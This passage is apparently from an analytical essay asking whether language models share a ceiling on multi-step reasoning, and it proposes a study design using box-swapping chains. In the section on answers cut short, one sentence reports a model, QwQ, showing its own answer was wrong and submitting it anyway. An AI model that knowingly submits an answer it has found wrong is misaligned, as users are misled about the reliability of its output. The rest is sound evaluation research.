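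Tempting options therefore do not explain everything. But this method cannot detect a ceiling common to all models, because a weakness that all 38 share would also appear in the 36 used for comparison, and the calculation would treat it as a property of the question.

Wrong answer keys have a more misleading effect, because they make good models look more alike than poor ones. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer gets marked wrong, and all of these models give the same answer. A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 3 questions in 100 have the wrong key, each question has four options, and models make unrelated errors spread evenly over the wrong options:

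| True error rate of both models | Score against the faulty key | Agreement when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | 36% |
| 10% | 87% | 73% |

The better models agree twice as often, even though they share no weakness. Most of the questions marked wrong for both models are ones both answered correctly, but the answer key is faulty. These accuracies are realistic, since the best model in the HELM data, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 88%. Faulty keys may therefore explain some of the rise in agreement as accuracy increases.

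A law question in the Stanford copy of the data is a possible example. It asks how a court would rule on a state's signature requirement for new candidates. The keyed answer is D, but none of the 71 models chose it. The page shows answers from six of the models, five of which chose B. The question might mislead every model, or the key might be wrong, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

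In most cases of this kind, the answer key is probably wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong keys using only the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones on a sound question, so Land and Bikel looked for questions where stronger models matched it less often. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% had the wrong key. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key worked almost as well, at 91.5%.

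These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's rulings on whether each answer key was wrong, which it based on the judgments of several strong models. If all the strong models made the same mistake, this procedure would mark a correct key as wrong. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand and found ordinary causes for the errors, such as mistakes copied from an older benchmark.

Models can fail on the same question for reasons other than a wrong answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another exam question that the models were not given. Only the hard questions could be evidence of a limit on reasoning.

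A preference for certain answer letters can also make errors look connected. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. If models differ in some specific skill, the questions that need it should form such a group. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct option. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern stayed with the letter instead of the question. The pattern depended largely on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

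Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. Only a marginal pattern remained, linked to a few models, including pairs of near-duplicates. The test would probably have detected a second skill as important as overall ability, but would have missed a skill half as important about four times in five. It also cannot detect a weakness that affects all 24 models equally, because it relies on differences between them.

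### How often two models are wrong together

The share of questions that two models both get wrong depends on how often each model errs and on how strongly their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, not per-step accuracies, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that uncorrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

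The error rates also limit the overlap. Joint error can be no higher than the better model's error rate, the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and no lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For example, if two models each fail 70% of questions, at least 40% of the questions must be ones that both fail.

Suppose that one model has an error rate of 10% and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on 0.5% of questions. If the better model fails only where the other one does, both fail on 5%. The same two scores are therefore compatible with a tenfold range, and the overlap could even be zero if the models avoided each other's mistakes. The correlations in between give:

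| Correlation ρ | Joint error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5.0% |

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are averages from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models with public weights, from five families, on true and false claims. In their main comparison, they used a simple classifier, called a probe, instead of the models' written answers. They trained the probe to read from a model's internal state whether the model treated a claim as true, then measured how often the probes for two models both accepted the same false claim.

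The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models got wrong hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but the share both models got wrong was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

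Under the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint error in these experiments, so a modest drop in correlation reduced joint error by about one percentage point. A partner from another family may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit. Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

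Better models can therefore have more strongly correlated errors and still fail together less often. Suppose the two models in the example start with a correlation of 0.26 and a joint error of 2.2%. If both error rates halve, to 5% and 2.5%, while the correlation rises to 0.36, the joint error falls to about 1.4%. The trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found does not show that the number of questions no model can answer is growing, or even staying the same.

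### Questions that every model misses

If the whole industry shares a ceiling, there should be questions that no developer's model can answer. The all-wrong rate is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong. Josef Chen studied this rate in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) because many companies send each question to several models and pick one of their answers. When every model is wrong, no method of picking can help, so such a system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate.

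Comparisons between pairs of models cannot determine this rate. Imagine three models, A, B and C, and two sets of four questions:

| Question | Models wrong in the first set | Models wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both sets, each model misses two questions and each pair of models misses exactly one question together, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same across the sets. But the all-wrong rate is 25% in the first set and zero in the second, so measuring it requires counting the questions that all the models miss.

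Chen did this for 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of early 2026 and many small, cheap ones. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. In the June 2026 version of the paper, all 67 models missed the same 17 of the 330 problems they had all attempted, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would miss only about 2%. Chen interpreted the excess as a sign of shared blind spots, and found similar results on harder mathematics, competitive programming, and science questions without answer options.

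This looked like good evidence for a shared ceiling because the problems required several steps and models from many developers failed on them, including the newest models.

Chen later audited the results and published the corrections in September 2026 on the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). All 17 failures came from the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was defective. Some of the stored answers, for example, had a form such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any model's response. In the remaining case an answer had been cut short. The corrected count is zero, and the best model's score is 98.8% instead of the 83.6% in the June paper. The other results changed too:

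| Test | Missed by every model, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | None |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | None |
| GPQA science questions without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, answered directly | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Reviewers who didn't know how the one remaining question had been graded judged it ambiguous. Most of the ten science questions had been impossible to answer without their options, so the new test used only the 54 questions that still made sense without them. Five language models judged the answers. If an answer counts as correct only when all five accept it, every model fails the same four questions, so the finding of zero shared failures depends partly on the grading rule.

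The June abstract still has the old figures, so anyone who relies on it will greatly overstate the evidence for shared failure. The paper had described correcting an earlier grading fault that had lowered one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The remaining faults were harder to notice because they affected every model alike.

Faults of this kind look almost exactly like a shared ceiling, because when no response can match the stored answer, every model fails, whatever its developer, size or release date. In a larger group of models, a real gap in ability is less likely to make them all fail, but a defective answer always does. The apparent excess over the pairwise prediction therefore grew with the number of models.

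The true rate could be above zero even though the count is zero. If β is the share of such problems that every model gets wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of 330 is (1 − β)³³⁰. This falls to 5% when β is about 0.9%, so an all-wrong rate of up to roughly 1% remains plausible for problems like these. For the 54 science questions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 5%.

The zero is also limited evidence, because a correct answer from any one of the 67 models removes a question from the count, even if that answer was lucky. The best model now solves nearly every MATH-500 problem, so the test is too easy to show where the leading models' limits lie. The audit removes apparent evidence for a shared ceiling, but it cannot rule out a ceiling at greater depths.

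### A similar audit in physics

Grading errors have also distorted comparisons between the newest models on harder questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. For the three that draw on public exercises, they examined 152 cases where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. The model was at fault in only four. In one of the others, the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the stored answer, √6P/18.

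The researchers also checked three benchmarks with original questions written by experts. One is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They corrected the answers, and repaired or removed faulty questions:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
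| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

Correcting faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt revealed larger differences between developers' models. On Humanity's Last Exam, three companies' models had all scored below 50% and within about six points of one another, which looked like a common barrier. After the corrections, the models score far higher and are about 14 points apart. On CritPt, the gap between the best and worst models grew from about 15 to 33 points.

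The scores before and after do not cover exactly the same questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had always missed, so removing the faulty ones probably raised its score more than the other models'. This may explain part of its lead on that exam, but probably not the other two models' gains of 24 to 29 points.

### Answers cut short

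Models can also fail on the same questions because they all reach their output limit, as some did on long puzzles. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small ICLR 2026 workshop study, shows how much overlap this can create. Rathva gave 15 competition problems to three reasoning models with public weights: QwQ 32B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning 14B. Each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is very little for such problems.

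QwQ solved four problems and failed 11, while the DeepSeek model solved three and failed 12. The DeepSeek model failed every problem that QwQ failed. Unrelated errors would have produced an overlap of about nine problems. An overlap of 11 is the largest possible with these scores, so judged by overlap alone, the case for shared failure is as strong as it could be.

Yet Rathva attributes 8 of the 11 errors analyzed to answers that reached the length limit. In some cases, a model had found the right approach and was one step from the answer. All three models had the same limit, so their answers to the longest problems were all cut off.

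Two of the 11 errors were shared false deductions. On one problem, all three models made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756. This is the kind of error that a common weakness in reasoning would produce. QwQ accepted the DeepSeek model's wrong answer when reviewing it.

The remaining error came from a separate run with twice the length limit, so the limit does not explain it. QwQ correctly showed that its own answer, 34, was wrong, and then submitted it anyway.

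With only 11 errors, the true share of shared deductions could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The published figures are also not quite consistent. Rathva reports that only one of the 12 answers that ended naturally was wrong, but also that all three models reached their shared wrong answer without being cut off. The study therefore illustrates that both kinds of failure occur, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

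### How little of the evidence concerns composition

Most of these studies did not test compositional reasoning. The sample questions in the Stanford data ask, for example, which statement is true of facial nerve palsy or what the most massive subatomic particle is. A model that gets such a question wrong usually lacks a fact. Gorbett and colleagues used claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", which involve a single comparison. Models could agree on errors like these because their similar training data have the same gaps, so the agreement does not show that they have the same trouble combining steps.

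Some of the tests do require several steps. Goel and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, which includes tasks such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. Similarity between models rose with accuracy in every category of the benchmark. But the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the answer options, so the models presumably answered without written reasoning. Tieman and Markou included GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the AIME mathematics competition. All five models in a group failed the same GSM8K question so rarely that the researchers had to leave GSM8K out of their analysis of groups.

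Chen's and Rathva's mathematics problems come closest to testing composition. One set produced no shared failures after the audit, and the other has only 15 problems.

Even a large overlap in errors on multi-step problems would need careful interpretation, because models tend to fail on the problems with more steps. Suppose two models each do every step with 99% accuracy, and their errors on individual steps are independent. Half of the problems in a test have 10 steps and half have 500. Under the p^N formula, each model solves 90% of the short problems and fewer than 1% of the long ones. Over the whole test, both models are wrong on about 50% of the problems, whereas multiplying their overall error rates predicts about 30%. The correlation between their errors on whole problems is 0.81, even though their errors on individual steps are unrelated.

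Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty had only a slight effect on similarity, but their questions were not designed to vary in depth. To test long chains, one would have to compare errors among problems of the same depth, which removes the correlation in the example.

None of these studies checked whether the models could do each step of a failed problem separately. When several models miss the same multi-step question, the cause may therefore be one fact that none of them knows.

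## A test that could tell a shared ceiling from progress

To test for a ceiling, researchers have to give the same problems to several companies' models over several releases. No published study appears to do this. Chapra and colleagues came closest, but they tested only one release from each developer.

A fuller study could also check a published ceiling. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked twelve models from six organisations to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Every model's accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. If accuracy follows p^N, that means error rates of 2.2% to 3.6% per swap, a narrow range for models as different as Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini. Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the architecture, partly because training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy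 by less than one percentage point.

But they ran the reasoning models at medium effort, and they describe those models' depths as lower bounds. OpenAI's models went from 22 swaps (GPT-4o) to 31 (o3-mini) and 29 (o3), which could mean there is a ceiling near 30 or could reflect the effort setting. The limit also rose with model size, from 19 or 20 swaps for the small Llama and Qwen models to 28 for the large ones.

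### The problems

The main task needs easy steps that a solver cannot skip or do out of order. A good starting point is the task in *Debugging code world models* (2026), which tracks five values through a series of rearrangements. In a version for this study, five boxes hold a key, a coin, a ring, a stamp and a shell. Each step is a card that names a box to look in and, for each object that might be there, two other boxes to swap. For example, the model might have to look in box 3, then swap boxes 1 and 2 if it holds the key, boxes 4 and 5 if it holds the coin, and so on. The model reads N cards and gives the final contents of all five boxes.

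The swap a card requires depends on the current arrangement, so a solver cannot easily combine the cards in pairs, as it could the numbers in a sum. The object in the named box stays where it is, so the same card never turns two different arrangements into the same one. A mistake therefore stays in the answer unless another mistake happens to undo it. A solver that notices that every card makes exactly one swap can rule out half of the 120 possible arrangements, but a guess would still succeed less than 2% of the time.

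Each step must be easy enough for models to do on its own, because a test they fail at the first step can't show how many steps they can chain. Sinha and colleagues worried that models might learn to add up their word lists in parallel, so they also tried chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could not multiply two matrices.

The study needs more than one task, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% depth ranged from about 5 to 53 across Chapra and colleagues' three tasks. Their alliances task could be the second. The third could come from *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% to 20% as the procedures grew longer. It also fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead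 of only the previous one. The study should therefore hold this distance constant while varying the length.

A program generates all the problems from random seeds. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for structured argument, makes this reproducible by ensuring that the same seed and settings always give the same problem, and it records the accepted seeds and the number of rejected candidates. For this test, the researchers would publish the program and a cryptographic fingerprint of the seeds before the first run, and the seeds themselves only at the end. Companies can log the questions they receive, so later rounds should mix old problems with fresh ones. If a new release does better on the old problems than on the fresh ones, it has probably been trained on them.

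### Why nobody can guarantee unseen combinations

Tests of compositional generalisation usually split a set of problems into a training set and a test set. The training set includes every part the problems are built from, but some combinations of those parts appear only in the test set. Xu, Wang and Wang argue in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (ACL, July 2026) that this split no longer works for models trained on huge collections of text, because such a model may have seen the held-out combinations before the experiment began. They call this combination leakage, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can rule it out.

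Their alternative shows the model all 16 examples of a rule that turns four letters into a 4 × 4 grid, and the model has to write a program that reproduces them. A program that captures the rule needs a table of size 40, while one that lists the examples needs a table of size 320. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 out of 100 on this measure when each letter controlled one row of the grid. It scored less than 1 when each letter controlled four scattered cells, although the examples contained enough information in both cases.

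This measures whether a model discovers a rule, not how long it can follow one. It also does not predict whether the model can apply the same rule. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen-Max predicted every held-out grid correctly in the row version, but its programs scored only 47.

A study of depth can use random rules instead. The box task has 38,880 possible cards, which make about 59 trillion sequences of three. A new random chain of ten cards has almost certainly never appeared anywhere, so the model cannot have memorised its answer. The model may still have practised on similar puzzles about boxes and swaps, and no study design can rule that out while training data are secret.

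A new sequence can also pose the same problem as an old one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two sequences of steps composition equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. In the box task, a card followed by a copy of itself is equivalent to doing nothing, because the second copy undoes the first one's swap. A chain that contains such a pair is therefore equivalent to one two steps shorter.

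Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some sequences of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on others. Models that gave only a final answer got up to about 80% of the new sequences right when each had an equivalent in the training set, and almost none when it did not. The result depends on how strictly equivalents are excluded from the test. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, the models scored 84% on supposedly new sequences. When agreement on 1% of inputs was enough, they scored 4%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination of operations is new only if its overall effect is new.

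For the box task, the generator can check this completely by working out where a chain sends each of the 120 starting arrangements. Two unrelated chains of four or more cards give the same result for about two of the 120 by chance. The generator should reject any chain that gives the same result as a published example for 12 or more arrangements, and any chain in which neighbouring swaps cancel.

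Pruthi and colleagues are also concerned with module coverage, which is how similarly the training and test sets distribute each kind of step over positions and neighbours. Accuracy fell steadily as the two sets diverged, even for models that wrote out intermediate results. The generator should therefore use each box and each swap equally often at every position. Long problems will still differ from short examples, because a model that has seen only four-card examples has never seen a card in position 60. A tenth of the long problems should come with a full-length worked example, to test whether that alone restores accuracy.

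### Models and conditions

Three releases from each of three developers make nine models. In December 2026 a reasonable choice, if the companies still offer them all, would be:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2
- **Google:** Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

All nine answer the same problems within a few weeks, through one simple harness that keeps everything the model has written, since a harness can change scores as much as a new model can. They work under four conditions:

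| Condition | What the model may do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reason at length without tools | The main 50% depth |
| Immediate answer | Give only the final arrangement | Depth inside the network |
| Code | Write and run programs | Failures unrelated to carrying out the steps |
| Single steps | Apply one card to a given arrangement | Per-step accuracy in isolation |

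A short program solves the box task at any depth. A model that fails even when it can use code has probably misread the rules, made a formatting error or been graded against a faulty answer key. Guo and colleagues gave their models a perfect solver for the swapping puzzle, and scores on the longer problems rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. They trace the remaining failures to formatting, parsing and copying.

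The single steps are taken from the chains so that they are as hard as the steps within them. Measuring a strong model's error rate takes many single steps, because a model that makes no mistakes in n steps could still have an error rate of about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 steps without a mistake.

Every model gets the same output budget, which must be large enough for the longest chain. Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, and if a run reached this limit without an answer, they repeated it with the model's maximum context length. The study should also repeat a tenth of the longest problems with twice the budget. If scores rise, the budget was too small and the measured depth is a lower bound. If the best model still succeeds on the longest chain that fits, the researchers should make each step harder, perhaps by using ten boxes.

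Chains start at one card and double in length until every model's accuracy falls below 10%. Each prompt contains one problem. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put ten problems in each prompt, and errors within a prompt were so strongly correlated that on one task 100 answers gave about as much information as 20 independent ones.

For a human baseline, 120 people with pencil and paper could each solve eight chains of up to 64 cards, plus 20 single steps. This would give about 137 chain answers at each of seven depths, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The baseline would show whether the instructions are clear and how quickly careful people lose accuracy as the chains get longer.

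Reviewers then inspect every problem that all nine models miss. Nobody can reliably redo 500 swaps by hand, so someone who has not seen the first program writes a second one to recalculate the answer. The reviewers check the wording, the format and each model's first wrong step.

### Fitting accuracy against depth

The basic analysis fits

accuracy = c × p^N

to each model's results, choosing the values of c and p that make the observed numbers of correct answers most likely. The new term, c, is the accuracy that would remain if the chain had no steps. A value below 1 indicates failures unrelated to depth, such as unreadable answers or misunderstood instructions. Two of Panda and colleagues' models, for example, scored close to zero at every length. Their c would be close to zero, and they would reveal nothing about a limit on depth.

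Without c, a formatting fix can look like progress. Suppose a release has p = 0.98 but loses a fifth of its answers to formatting errors, so c = 0.8. Its accuracy falls to 50% at 23 steps. If the next release fixes only the formatting, this 50% depth rises to 34 steps. The researchers should therefore compare ln(0.5) / ln(p), the depth at which accuracy falls to half of c. This halving depth is 34 steps for both releases, and it equals the 50% depth when c is 1.

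Chapra and colleagues excluded unreadable and cut-off answers from their fit. This can make a model look better than it is if long chains get cut off more often, so the study should calculate the results both with these answers excluded and with them counted as wrong. In Hou and colleagues' data, the choice moved the point of collapse by at most 5%.

Real accuracy curves may not follow p^N. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini models on repetitive tasks, and a constant error rate fit none of the 19 curves. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped more sharply than p^N allows, even when the models only had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. No step in that task depends on another, so a sharp drop is not evidence of trouble with composition. Guo and colleagues describe a similar pattern using an error rate that grows along the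 chain. For GPT-4o, they fit a rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, which lowers the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% from about 34 steps to 22.

Agents can do better or worse on longer tasks than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on short tasks and on tasks about four times as long. A small Qwen model succeeded on 22% of the longer tasks, below the 33% predicted from its short-task score. But the average over all ten models was 50.5%, above the roughly 34% that a constant error rate would predict.

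The study should therefore also read each halving depth directly from the scores, without fitting a formula. However, the depth depends little on which curve is fitted. Hou and colleagues fitted four curve shapes, and the lengths at which accuracy collapsed agreed to within 15%.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose that one developer's three releases have per-step accuracies of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with c = 1. All the numbers in this table are invented:

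| Release | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps | 50% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (p = 0.98) | 72% | 52% | 27% | 8% | 34 |
| Second (p = 0.99) | 85% | 72% | 53% | 28% | 69 |
| Third (p = 0.995) | 92% | 85% | 73% | 53% | 138 |

If the ceiling were fixed, the second and third rows would look like the first, and the 50% depth would stay near 34 steps. All three releases would fail most problems at 200 steps, so the test needs a wide range of depths.

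### How many problems the study needs

Chapra and colleagues ran 40 trials at each depth. At that sample size, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 15 points either way. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

To tell two accuracies a₁ and a₂ apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

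n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

problems. For 50% and 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 390. At a depth of 34, this difference corresponds to a 50% depth that has risen from 34 to 46. A doubled 50% depth would raise accuracy there to 71%, and about 80 problems would be enough to detect it.

Giving every model the same problems can reduce the number needed, because only problems that one model solves and the other misses affect the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for these paired tests. If two models score 50% and 60% and differ on 30% of problems, instead of the 50% expected from unrelated errors, about 230 problems are enough to detect the difference. But many errors in a long chain may be random slips that the models don't share, so 400 problems at each depth is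 safer.

If the formula holds, testing ten depths from 1 to 512 cards would give the fitted 50% depth a margin of about 7%, or two to three steps in 34. The main condition needs 108,000 answers across nine models and three tasks.

Failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed, so the researchers should define "flat" before the first run. They could define it, for example, as a change of less than 25% in the halving depth over three releases, and should require the whole margin of error to lie inside that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The same-model comparison is worth copying because the paper cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

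Nine models also make 36 pairs, and one or two of those would seem to differ by chance alone. When *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software, corrected a public leaderboard for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. The study should therefore have one main comparison per developer, the trend in that developer's halving depth.

### Measuring shared errors

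The study compares errors only among problems of the same depth, so length alone cannot create an overlap. The excess overlap is the share of problems that both models miss minus the product of their error rates.

Some chains may still be harder than others of the same length. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) re-examines two leaderboards and finds that the correlation between models' errors is much weaker, and sometimes slightly negative, after accounting for question difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers would hide a weakness they all share, as in Tieman and Markou's study. In the box task, difficulty can be estimated independently, for example from how often a chain returns to the same box or how often people get it wrong.

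Each model should also attempt 100 problems at every depth, five times each, because systematic errors will persist across attempts while random slips will often disappear. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around its average, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 on robust measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key, and removing those questions changed little, so models can share real errors, at least in estimation. The paper did not test composition.

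### What each explanation predicts

| Measure | Fixed shared ceiling | Shared limit that moves | Artefact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving depth over releases | Flat for all developers | Rises for all developers | Changes with the budget or format |
| Halving depth across developers | Similar | Similar, and rising together | Follows each model's output limit |
| c | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Often well below 1 until the test is repaired |
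| Steps alone and in chains | Only steps alone improve | Steps in chains improve | Gap closes when models get more room |
| Twice the output budget | No change | Little change | Scores rise if length was the problem |
| Immediate answers | Flat, at a lower depth | Rise, perhaps more slowly | Share any fault in the rules or key |
| Code | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Still fails if the rules or key are faulty |
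| Excess error overlap | Persists in new releases | Shrinks or moves to longer chains | Concentrated in faulty or cut-off problems |
| Problems a whole generation misses | Sound, at the same depths each time | Sound, at greater depths each time | Mostly faulty or cut off |
| People | Succeed where models fail | No clear prediction | Fail the same problems or dispute the key |

The trend in halving depth matters most. If halving depth doubled for two developers, with the same budget and a steady c, there could be no fixed ceiling at the old depth. If one developer were far ahead of the others, that would show the ceiling was not shared. Error overlap is less decisive, because models could share a depth limit and still fail on different problems.

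If depths stayed flat for all three developers, that would refute the moving limit over that period. It would support a ceiling on composition only if the models had improved at single steps. If they had stalled on single steps too, they might just have stopped getting better at following cards.

The artefact explanation fails if accuracy still falls faster than expected from accuracy on single steps, even though c is close to 1, extra budget makes no difference, code works almost every time and the audit finds the problems sound. If depths rose for one developer and stayed flat for the other two, none of the three explanations would fit well, and the result would suggest that one company had found a method the others lacked.

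### What the design could still miss

Developers can train models on problems from the published generator, and a model trained on millions of card chains may improve at little else. The researchers could keep one of the three tasks secret until the last round and see whether scores on it rise as much as on the other two. Companies could also run code without disclosing it, which would inflate the scores of a model that is supposed to work unaided.

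The cards supply the plan, so the study measures how well models carry out steps, not how well they choose them. It also uses the same kind of step throughout, so models could pass the box task at great depth and still fail on mixed steps like those in *AgentCoMa*.

Three releases cover only about a year, so a flat halving depth may reflect a pause in progress rather than a ceiling. Even if the depth doubles twice, it may still be approaching a ceiling at several thousand steps.
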